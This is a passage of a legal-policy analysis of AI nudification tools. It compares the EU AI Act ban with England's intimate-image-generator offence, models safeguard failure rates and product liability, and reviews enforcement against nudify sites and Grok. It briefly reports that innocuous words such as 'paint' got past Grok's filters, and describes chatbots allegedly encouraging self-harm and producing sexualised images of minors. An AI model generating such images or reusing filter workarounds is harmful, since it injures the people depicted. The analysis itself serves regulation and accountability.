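| Test of purpose | Intended purpose, judged mainly from the provider's materials | What a reasonable person would consider in all the circumstances |
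| General products | Covered if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate | Covered only if supplied "for use as" a generator |
| Consent | Part of the definition of banned intimate material | Relevant only to the defence |
| Safeguards required | Reasonable and adequate | All reasonable steps |
| Who proves the point about safeguards | In principle the authority, though a provider will need test results | The accused |
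| People who use the tool | Deployers who use it for the prohibited purpose | Not covered by this offence |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Three years in prison, a fine or both |

The EU ban applies to providers once they release a system, while the English offence can apply as soon as somebody makes one. A programmer who builds an undressing tool and shows it to nobody may already have committed the English offence, but would not have broken the EU's rule for providers.

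The laws also assess safeguards differently. An EU authority considers how well the measures work compared with the state of the art, while an English court considers what the defendant did. A mediocre filter could satisfy the English test if nothing better was reasonably available, and an excellent one could fail if the provider had omitted a cheap and obvious further step.

### Is a 3% failure rate adequate?

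Suppose users of a general photo editor make 10,000 requests a month to undress people in photos without their consent, and its safeguards fail 3% of the time. The editor then produces 300 abusive images a month, compared with up to 10,000 without safeguards. A provider could describe this as a 97% reduction, and a victims' group as ten people a day. Neither law sets a number for deciding whether such safeguards are adequate.

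The figure of 3% per request may also understate what a persistent user can achieve. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.97^k

The chance of getting at least one image is about 26% after ten attempts and slightly over 50% after 23. If the 10,000 requests come from 1,000 users who each try ten times, around 260 of those users will get at least one image. In reality, attempts are not independent, because a user who finds wording that works can reuse it and post it on a forum. The safeguards may then fail almost every time someone uses that wording. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to ask whether an output is reproducible.

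If the provider in this example also suspended each account after its third refused request, the 1,000 users would make about 3,000 attempts and get about 90 images. That would cut the number of abusive images by more than two thirds with the same filter, at least until users opened new accounts. A provider that could suspend accounts but did not would have trouble proving to an English jury that it took "all reasonable steps". It would also have trouble persuading an EU authority, since recital 12 includes abuse detection among its measures.

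A stricter filter also refuses more lawful requests. Suppose the editor also handles 5 million lawful requests a month, and that a stricter setting would halve the failure rate to 1.5% but refuse a further 0.1% of lawful requests. Each month it would prevent 150 abusive images and block 5,000 lawful edits, such as edits to beach photographs, or about 33 for each abusive image prevented. Most people would accept this, because the lasting harm an abusive image can do is worse than the annoyance of a blocked edit. If the provider instead cut the failure rate to 0.01% by refusing a fifth of lawful edits, many would think it had gone beyond what was reasonable.

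Somebody also has to check that the rate really is 3%, which the provider's ordinary records will not show. They contain about 9,700 refusals, but the 300 failures look like normal output because the filter did not recognise them. If the editor produces 5 million images a month, a random check of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.6 abusive images. Testers therefore have to send abusive requests deliberately and count the failures. Three failures in 100 requests are statistically consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8.5%, or 100 to 850 images a month. Thirty failures in 1,000 narrow the range to roughly 210 to 430 images. The choice of requests matters even more than their number, since a tester who tries only blunt demands will report a much lower failure rate than one who tries the workarounds shared on forums.

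The provider first decides, before release, whether its safeguards are adequate. In the EU, a national authority or the AI Office can disagree, a court can review their decision, and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the article means. In England and Wales, prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and magistrates or a jury decide whether the steps taken were reasonable.

On these figures, a 3% failure rate probably should not count as adequate if the provider doesn't suspend accounts, because it could cheaply remove most of the remaining abuse. If the provider does suspend accounts and promptly blocks reported tricks, letting through 90 images a month is defensible, as long as competing editors do no better.

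### Is the standard too vague?

Neither law sets a permitted failure rate, a required test or a compulsory list of measures. A small provider that guesses wrong about what is required may face a large fine, or in England its director may face prison. It is reasonable to object that a company should be able to find out whether its product is legal before releasing it.

The usual reply is that the state of the art shows what counts as adequate. An authority could send the same 1,000 requests to a provider's editor and to five competing ones. If the competitors blocked 98% or more and the provider blocked 60%, the provider could hardly claim it had no warning. A fixed threshold would be easier to look up but worse in practice, because it would depend on the choice of test requests and a new trick could make it obsolete within weeks. English law has also long used standards of this kind. Under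 the Food Safety Act 1990, for example, a seller of unsafe food has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

This reply assumes that there is a settled state of the art to consult. Food companies can draw on decades of inspections and written standards, but providers of image editors have little of either. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes some of companies' difficulties with the AI Act to late technical standards. Its recitals call for faster work on standards for high-risk systems, but not for the prohibitions in Article 5. The leading companies' practice is also an imperfect guide because, as Koever notes, users can get round the prompt blocking at OpenAI and Google.

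The objection is therefore weak for a provider like C's, which has no safeguards and does not need a technical standard to know that this is inadequate. It is fairly strong for a company whose filter stops nine requests in ten, because two competent regulators could disagree about whether that is adequate. The final guidelines could help by naming a few measures that every hosted editor should have and describing how to test them.

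### Applying both laws to A, B and C

The operator of A, the undressing website, breaks the EU rule if its own materials offer to undress people without their consent. If it rewrites them to say that the site is only for adults with pictures of themselves, the intended purpose becomes arguable. But non-consensual images remain a foreseeable and reproducible result, so the operator needs adequate safeguards. For a system meant to produce intimate images, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

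Few existing sites seem likely to meet that requirement. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that their main precaution is to have users confirm, through checkboxes and pop-up warnings, that they have consent. These confirmations don't establish that the person pictured agreed. To avoid abusing a real person, the investigators tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

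The test is limited because the person in the picture did not exist. An operator could say that its site would have refused a photograph of a real woman, and an outsider cannot lawfully check by uploading one without her permission. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how these sites process uploads or a protected testing scheme using real photographs donated for the purpose. Nine of the ten most visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect, which is more a failure of enforcement than of drafting.

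A also fails the English test, because a reasonable person would conclude that the operator supplies it for making intimate images. The claim about consenting adults matters only to the defence, which would require the operator to prove that it took all reasonable steps. A prosecutor could ask why it never required a live camera check to match the customer's face to the photograph.

B should be lawful under both laws. In the EU, this depends on the quality of its safeguards, so the provider needs recent test results and a record of correcting reported failures. In England, a reasonable person would probably conclude that the provider supplies B for ordinary editing, in which case there is no offence. If a court disagreed, the provider's defence would be that it took all reasonable steps, and the same records would be its best evidence.

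The EU ban covers system C, although C passed most of the older tests. Anyone can get a nude image from C by typing a request, the provider should have expected people to try, and C has no safeguards to prevent it. The provider can make C lawful by adding the safeguards that system B has.

The English answer is less certain because it depends on the meaning of "for use as". C's provider would argue that it supplies a photo editor, much as a shop supplies kitchen knives for cooking although some buyers misuse them. Prosecutors could reply that Parliament did not write "primarily" or "solely", and that a defence based on safeguards would be pointless if the offence covered only tools built for abuse. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the offence does not mention consent, so sellers of tools meant for consenting adults would also need the defence.

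The outcome would probably depend on the circumstances. It is hard to argue that a newly launched editor with no filter and no record of abuse is supplied for making intimate images. The argument is easier if the provider has received hundreds of complaints, knows that undressing brings in a good part of its subscriptions and still leaves the filter off. An English prosecutor would therefore want the logs and staff messages that help to prove inducement, while an EU authority could act against C after testing the product.

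## Design defect claims in product liability law

Public authorities handle most enforcement of the EU and English bans, but a woman can also sue the company whose tool someone used to turn her photograph into a fake nude image. In a design defect claim, she argues that a safer design would have prevented the harm, and she does not have to show what the company intended or how it advertised the tool. People have brought such claims over cars, ladders and power tools for decades, and since 2024 American claimants have brought them against chatbot makers.

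### Two ways to judge a design

American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and the states differ over which they apply.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. A ladder that folds under a person of average weight fails this test, and jurors can judge that without hearing from an engineer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI partly on this basis. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

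The consumer expectations test works poorly for image tools because the injured person is usually not the customer. Many states let bystanders sue, as Florida has since 1976, but the test still depends on what consumers expect. System A, the undressing website, does what its customers expect when it produces a nude picture.

The risk-utility test compares the harm a maker should have foreseen with the usefulness of the product. Its best-known version is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. A design is defective under section 2(b) if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant normally has to propose the alternative and show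 that it was practicable. California law is more favorable to claimants, who may use either test. Under the risk-utility test, once they prove that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

An article in the National Law Review questions whether the alternative-design test can work for language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. This is a problem if the claimant argues that the developer should have trained the model differently. It matters much less for System C, the general editor without safeguards, because the claimant can ignore what happens inside the model and point to System B, which has the same weights and a filter, as a working example of the alternative design.

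### What a safeguard has to be worth

The general photo editor in the last section received 10,000 requests a month to undress people, and its safeguards stopped 97% of them. Suppose those safeguards cost €3 million a year and also wrongly refuse lawful edits worth €1 million to the people who wanted them. They prevent 9,700 abusive images a month, or 116,400 a year. If h is the average harm that one abusive image does, leaving the safeguards out is unreasonable when

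116,400 × h > €3,000,000 + €1,000,000

The safeguards are therefore worth their cost if the average image does more than about €34 of harm. These figures are invented, and no one has a reliable estimate of the average harm, but the threshold is low enough that one isn't needed. It would be met if one victim in 1,000 suffered €35,000 of harm, for example from losing a job, and the other 999 suffered none. For comparison, American federal law lets people claim a fixed $150,000 when someone discloses a real intimate image of them without their consent.

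The same method shows where a provider may reasonably stop adding safeguards. Suppose a stricter filter would halve the failure rate but cost €500,000 a year and refuse another 60,000 lawful edits worth 50 cents each. Suppose also that staff could catch every remaining abusive image by checking all 60 million edits a year, at 10 cents each.

| Step | Extra cost a year, including lost edits | Extra abusive images prevented a year | Harm per image at which the step pays |
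|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 97% filter | €4,000,000 | 116,400 | €34 |
| Make the filter stricter | €530,000 | 1,800 | €294 |
| Have staff check every edit | €6,000,000 | 1,800 | €3,333 |

Each step needs its own comparison, because a claimant who presented all three as one package could cite a cost of only €88 per image prevented, hiding how expensive the last step is. The last step would also have strangers looking through everybody's family photographs, a drawback that the table omits.

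If half the people the filter stopped got their picture from another tool, the first threshold would double to about €69. A small provider would also face a higher cost per image, because it would spread the fixed cost over fewer abusive images. It might do better to switch off edits to photographs of people, and a court could treat that as the reasonable alternative.

### Foreseeable misuse and other people's crimes

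A user who makes a fake nude image of a colleague is more to blame than the company whose software he used. Under American law the company may still be liable, because a maker has to design for misuse it should foresee as well as for proper use.

The company can argue that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts generally reject that argument when the risk of that crime is what made the design unsafe. A company that sells a front-door lock that opens with a hairpin can't blame the burglar, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out. The same reasoning would apply to a filter meant to stop users from generating undressed images of people.

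Legislators can exempt a product from the risk-benefit test, though they have not done so for image editors. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), victims of a mass shooting in a San Francisco office building sued the maker of the gunman's weapons. California's Supreme Court ruled for the company because a state statute barred courts from finding a gun defective by weighing its benefits against its risks.

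What the maker had to foresee also matters. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case and argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a good defense against a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody about this man, but a weaker one against a design claim, because the foreseeability needed there is only that the maker should have expected some users to be dangerous.

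In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. She pleads both design defect and negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment, the claim used against someone who lends a car to a known drunk, depends on what the defendant knew about the particular person. Doe's position resembles that of a woman in a nudified photograph, because the alleged harm came from another person's use of a product she may never have used herself.

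### Section 230 and *Lemmon v. Snap*

American internet companies often end such cases early by invoking Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is the leading precedent on how this immunity affects design claims. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, left the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which printed the user's current speed on a photo. Two of the families sued, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for a picture taken at 100 miles an hour,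 and that the company knew or should have known this from news articles, an online petition and at least three earlier accidents.

The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, and the appeals court revived it. The judges reasoned that the duty to design a reasonably safe product has nothing to do with publishing, and that Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted. But they also said the parents could not blame Snap for carrying other users' pictures of dangerous driving, even if those pictures had encouraged the boys. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter the following month.

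Lawyers disagree about how far the decision goes. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought Section 230 probably still applies whenever an alleged design defect produces third-party content, which would cover most lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also stresses that claimants may not blame a company for what other people make with its tools. If they are right, a claim against an image-editing tool depends on who made the image.

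Section 230 helps the claimant here because it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that a company has no immunity for content it helped to create. Reason reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law does not protect content an AI company's own system creates, though the magazine calls the question hotly debated.

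When an image editor undresses a woman in a photograph, the user supplies a picture of her clothed and the provider's model generates the naked body, which is the part of the image that does the harm. The provider would say that it offers a neutral tool and that the user is the author, since the user chose the photograph and typed the instruction. That argument is hard to accept here, though it has some force when a chatbot repeats text that the user pasted in.

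So far the question has come up less often than commentators expected. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the first suits over conversational AI rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230. The immunity remains strong for companies that only distribute other people's products. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, though the claimants may amend their complaint. An app store that carried A would therefore have a better defence than A's own operator.

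### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the rulings of 2026

An AI company can also argue that its software is a service or a form of expression rather than a product. The most detailed ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. He shot himself in February 2024, moments after one of them urged him to "come home". His mother sued the company, its founders and Google.

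In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems or screen out indecent content, and characters programmed to stammer and hesitate like people. She also found that the defendants could owe a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were able to control.

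The parties settled before any court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The judge had answered the product question for one kind of claim, though only on the assumption that the mother's allegations were true, so Mondaq understates the ruling when it describes the question as still open.

Her distinction affects how someone should plead a case about a generated image. She noted that courts generally do not treat images as products, so a claimant who argues that the picture was defective will probably lose. The claimant can instead challenge a design choice by arguing that the image editor was defective because it had no filter. Google has tried to block such claims, arguing in a California case in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial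 Intelligence* (2026).

*Raine v. OpenAI* may produce a fuller answer. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* summarises his parents' allegation that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and even gave him instructions. According to OpenAI's defence, quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines, relatives and other help more than 100 times. That figure is evidence that safeguards existed, but the parents could also use it to argue that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

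By early 2026 the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation. The case has since become part of a larger proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in which one California judge handles many similar suits together. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", a description that the National Law Review contrasts with the proceeding's title. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the proceeding.

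Other rulings of 2026 have mostly been procedural. In April a federal judge refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the judge had "substantial doubt" that a parallel state case would resolve everything, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In September another federal judge declined to pause a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. None of these rulings decides whether an AI product was defectively designed, but they show that claimants can get past the first obstacles. This matters because companies often settle when they face handing over internal documents.

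### New statutes in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will soon give European claimants clearer rules. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) lists it among the reasons to expect more AI cases. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers argued over whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Software already on sale by that date stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it, and a major update could count as such a modification.

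The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the recitals refer to what the public at large may expect, which suits a victim who never bought the product.

Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A provider would argue that deliberately abusing a colleague is unreasonable and so is not covered. The victim could reply that the directive does not reduce a maker's liability merely because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. She could also argue that the product lacks the safety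 required by law, which is the other half of the definition of a defect, because the AI Act now requires adequate safeguards against this output.

Claimants often cannot inspect the software that injured them, so the directive makes their claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. It is arguable whether the AI Act's new prohibition counts as such a requirement, but a regulator's finding against a provider would strengthen a later claim. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company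 can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive has two limits that matter for intimate images. First, it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and some losses of property and data. A woman with a diagnosed depressive illness could claim, but one who was only humiliated and angry would have to rely on national privacy law, since the recitals say that an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. Second, the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a model is therefore exempt, while a company that builds a paid editor on it is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free model.

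U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents told a Senate committee about teenagers who died following conversations with chatbots. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal liability claim. Victims, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue, and states could keep or pass stronger laws, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. Like the NO FAKES bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

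### Why the test suits C better than A

C fell outside most of the earlier tests because many people use it lawfully, but lawful use is not by itself a defence to a design claim. A claimant can argue that C should have had B's filter without arguing that C should not exist, and on the figures above the filter's burden is small relative to the harm it prevents. B's provider could still face a claim, but the claimant would have to propose better safeguards than B already has, and the second and third rows of the table show how quickly the burden of improvement can rise.

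A is the worst of the five products, but a design defect claim against it is surprisingly difficult. It has no defect in the ordinary sense, because it does what its maker intended and what its customers paid for. A version that refused to undress people would be a different product, and courts are reluctant to treat a different product as an alternative design.

The Restatement addresses this problem by suggesting an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". In its example, a man gives his boss an exploding cigar as a joke, and it sets the boss's beard on fire. A court might hold the maker liable even though no safer cigar would work as well as a prank, because the product is so dangerous and so nearly useless. A closely resembles the cigar, and in both cases the victim is not the buyer. But the Restatement leaves courts free to reject the exception, so a claimant suing over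 A would be relying on a doctrine her state may not have adopted.

If the operator says that the site is only for adults with pictures of themselves, she might do better by accepting that claim. The live camera check that a prosecutor might ask about would then also be a reasonable alternative design, because it would preserve all the business the operator claims to have. The argument that protects A in a case about purpose would therefore count against it here.

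### What damages can do that a ban cannot

Only a civil claim is designed to compensate the victim. Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, and imprisoning an operator does not pay for the victim's therapy. An injured person can also sue when a regulator lacks the resources or interest to act, and her lawyers can demand the internal tests and staff messages that show what the company knew.

A civil court can sometimes stop harm as well as award damages for it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge in the Doe case ordered OpenAI to keep the former boyfriend's account locked until a further hearing and to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account before Doe sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it.

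However, a claim for damages usually requires a victim who has already been hurt, knows about the picture and can prove which tool made it. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat may never learn whether it came from A, C or a model on a classmate's computer. Many American states also restrict compensation for distress without physical injury. A regulator enforcing a ban can avoid these obstacles by testing the product itself.

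Few victims will sue, which weakens the deterrent. Suppose C's provider leaves out the filter, and one in 1,000 of the 116,400 people it would have protected each year wins €20,000. The provider pays about €2.3 million but saves €3 million on the filter, so leaving it out is still profitable even though every successful claimant is fully compensated. If one in 500 won, the provider would pay about €4.7 million, and the filter would be cheaper. Class actions therefore matter, because a single claimant can sue on behalf of thousands who would never have hired a lawyer.

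A ban can also change a product faster than a design defect claim can. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that after Minnesota prohibited nudification tools, Grok changed in the state before a judge had ruled on xAI's request to suspend the law. But a company can challenge a ban in a single lawsuit, and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that Minnesota's is now on hold. Suspending a statute does not by itself stop an injured person from suing under ordinary product liability law.

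## Enforcement against nudify apps and against Grok

Public authorities and one large technology company were suing the operators of nudify tools well before the EU and UK bans took effect. They had to use consumer, contract and online-safety law written for other purposes. These cases closed some sites and pushed others out of particular countries. At the end of 2025, Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, began producing sexualised images of real people on a very large scale. Its owner restricted it within weeks, but the main European investigations were still open in December 2026.

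### Cases against purpose-built tools

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024. His office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in the first half of that year, and blacked out their names in the public version of the complaint. California had no ban on nudify tools at the time, so Chiu relied on the state's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers sue a business for practices that other laws forbid, in this case the laws against CSAM and against intimate images made without consent. The sites' advertising was useful evidence. One site was advertised as a way for a man to get nude pictures of a woman without wasting time taking her on dates.

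In June 2025 one defendant, Briver LLC, settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent order against running such sites. Chiu's office said at the time that ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, though a site that only blocks Californians is still open to users elsewhere.

The same month, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong for breach of contract, because the company had kept buying advertisements that Meta's rules prohibit. As evidence, Meta used its own records, which showed at least 170 business accounts buying the advertisements. It asked for $289,000 to cover its costs. A contract claim is easy to prove because nobody has to decide what the app is for. But this one could only keep CrushAI off Meta's own services, and Meta did not address the fact that it had been paid for the advertisements.

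Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, based its action against a nudify provider on missing safeguards. In September 2025 it warned the British company that its services broke a mandatory industry standard requiring measures against the production of CSAM. Australians were visiting the services about 100,000 times a month, and pupils had used them on pictures of classmates. eSafety also pointed to the marketing, which included an option for "schoolgirl" images. The company faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million and withdrew from Australia that November.

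The British regulator Ofcom fined another operator, Itai Tech, £50,000 in the same month because its undressing site did not check visitors' ages. The rule exists to stop children from seeing pornography, so Itai Tech could have complied by checking ages while still undressing women for adult customers. Section 66I, the English offence of supplying an intimate-image generator, closes that gap. It came into force only at the end of June 2026, so there has been little time for a case to reach a verdict.

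### How Grok came to undress people

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada questioned X and xAI, Grok's developer, and published a timeline of Grok's image features in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). From August 2024, Grok could generate images. In March 2025, xAI gave the feature to @Grok, an account that answers requests in public threads on X, and about a month later users could also ask @Grok to edit pictures. A new model in July 2025 was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

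Users soon found that innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the safeguards. The companies said they began investigating on 28 December, the day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

Estimates of the scale vary, and the commissioner's office, which collected some of them, did not endorse any total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave 1.8 million for roughly the same period. The research group AI Forensics examined over 20,000 images from the week to 1 January and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Many of the images in these counts might be lawful under the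 EU ban, because it does not cover bikini pictures of adults.

User reports would have given a very different impression, as X had removed 126 posts on the basis of reports from Canada by 6 March. xAI told the commissioner's office that it had no reliable way to count abusive images made in its separate Grok app, so its logs could provide only limited evidence.

The marketing evidence is mixed. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies "marketed a 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity" (complaint quoted in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Elon Musk, who controls both companies, first laughed at the images of undressed people and also praised X's growth in users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). But on 14 January he wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity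 only for imaginary people (post reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A company can advertise fictional nudity without inviting customers to undress real people, so a claimant who had to prove inducement would also want internal messages.

The evidence on safeguards is stronger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, according to an outside estimate.

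xAI's first restriction was the subscription requirement on X. Late on 14 January it went further and limited image editing for all users, as Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports. AI Forensics had already seen the share of images with minimally dressed people fall to nearly 10% in a sample from 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come before the wider restriction. The subscription requirement may have caused it, or earlier unannounced changes, or users may simply have lost interest.

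The abuse did not stop entirely. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit generated images still on the platform. Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results in their own tests shortly before suing in November.

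### Regulators' cases against X and xAI

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. They blocked Grok in January and lifted the blocks within weeks, after the company promised better safeguards. European and Canadian regulators opened investigations instead.

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January under the UK's Online Safety Act. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it has to decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, used proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and removed it quickly. These questions amount to a missing-safeguards test, although the Act applies it to a social network and not to an image generator. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that, to gather evidence, Ofcom planned a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its staff would use X and Grok through accounts Ofcom controlled.

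The Act does not cover every version of Grok. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*, 2026). The boundary is awkward because the "Edit Image" button on X sent users to xAI's own website, where the editing took place. The law can apply to the picture if the user then posts it on X, but a picture that the user keeps or sends privately to friends may never fall within Ofcom's case.

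In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, a problem unrelated to Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service, or at least a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission accepted the omission,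 any platform could avoid the duty by placing its riskiest feature in a sister company.

Data protection authorities use a different legal theory, which is that a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to process it. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X on 17 February. JURIST's *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images* (2026) reports that the commission is examining whether X processed the data lawfully, built data protection into the design and carried out the required impact assessment. Two weeks earlier, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office had opened an investigation into both X and xAI (Figueiredo, 2026), so it can examine the part of Grok that Ofcom cannot.

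Canada's privacy commissioner has published the most complete decision. His office considered whether the companies had valid consent from the people pictured, and whether a reasonable person would think it appropriate to use personal information for an image service that could produce sexualised deepfakes. The companies admitted they had no process for obtaining consent. They argued that users, who choose the photograph and write the instruction, bear primary responsibility for the result, and that this use was "personal" and "artistic".

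The office rejected that defence because the companies had built the tool, hosted it, collected the photographs and offered the service as a business. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, interprets the decision as holding AI companies responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The reasoning works well for System C, the general editor without safeguards, because the authority does not have to decide the product's main purpose. It would be much harder to apply to the developer of an open-weight model, who never receives the photograph.

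On 11 June the office found that both companies had broken the law. The companies had by then added several layers of safeguards, but the office did not treat the matter as resolved because it said they had not shown that the safeguards worked. The commissioner had asked them to suspend the tool until it was safe, but they refused. He told reporters, "I can't force them to do it", according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). His office cannot issue fines or binding orders.

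France has treated the matter as a possible crime. Investigators raided X's Paris offices (European Business Magazine, *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*, 2026). By March, prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. If they could prove that, it would be better evidence of purpose than anything in the regulators' cases.

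### Lawsuits in the United States

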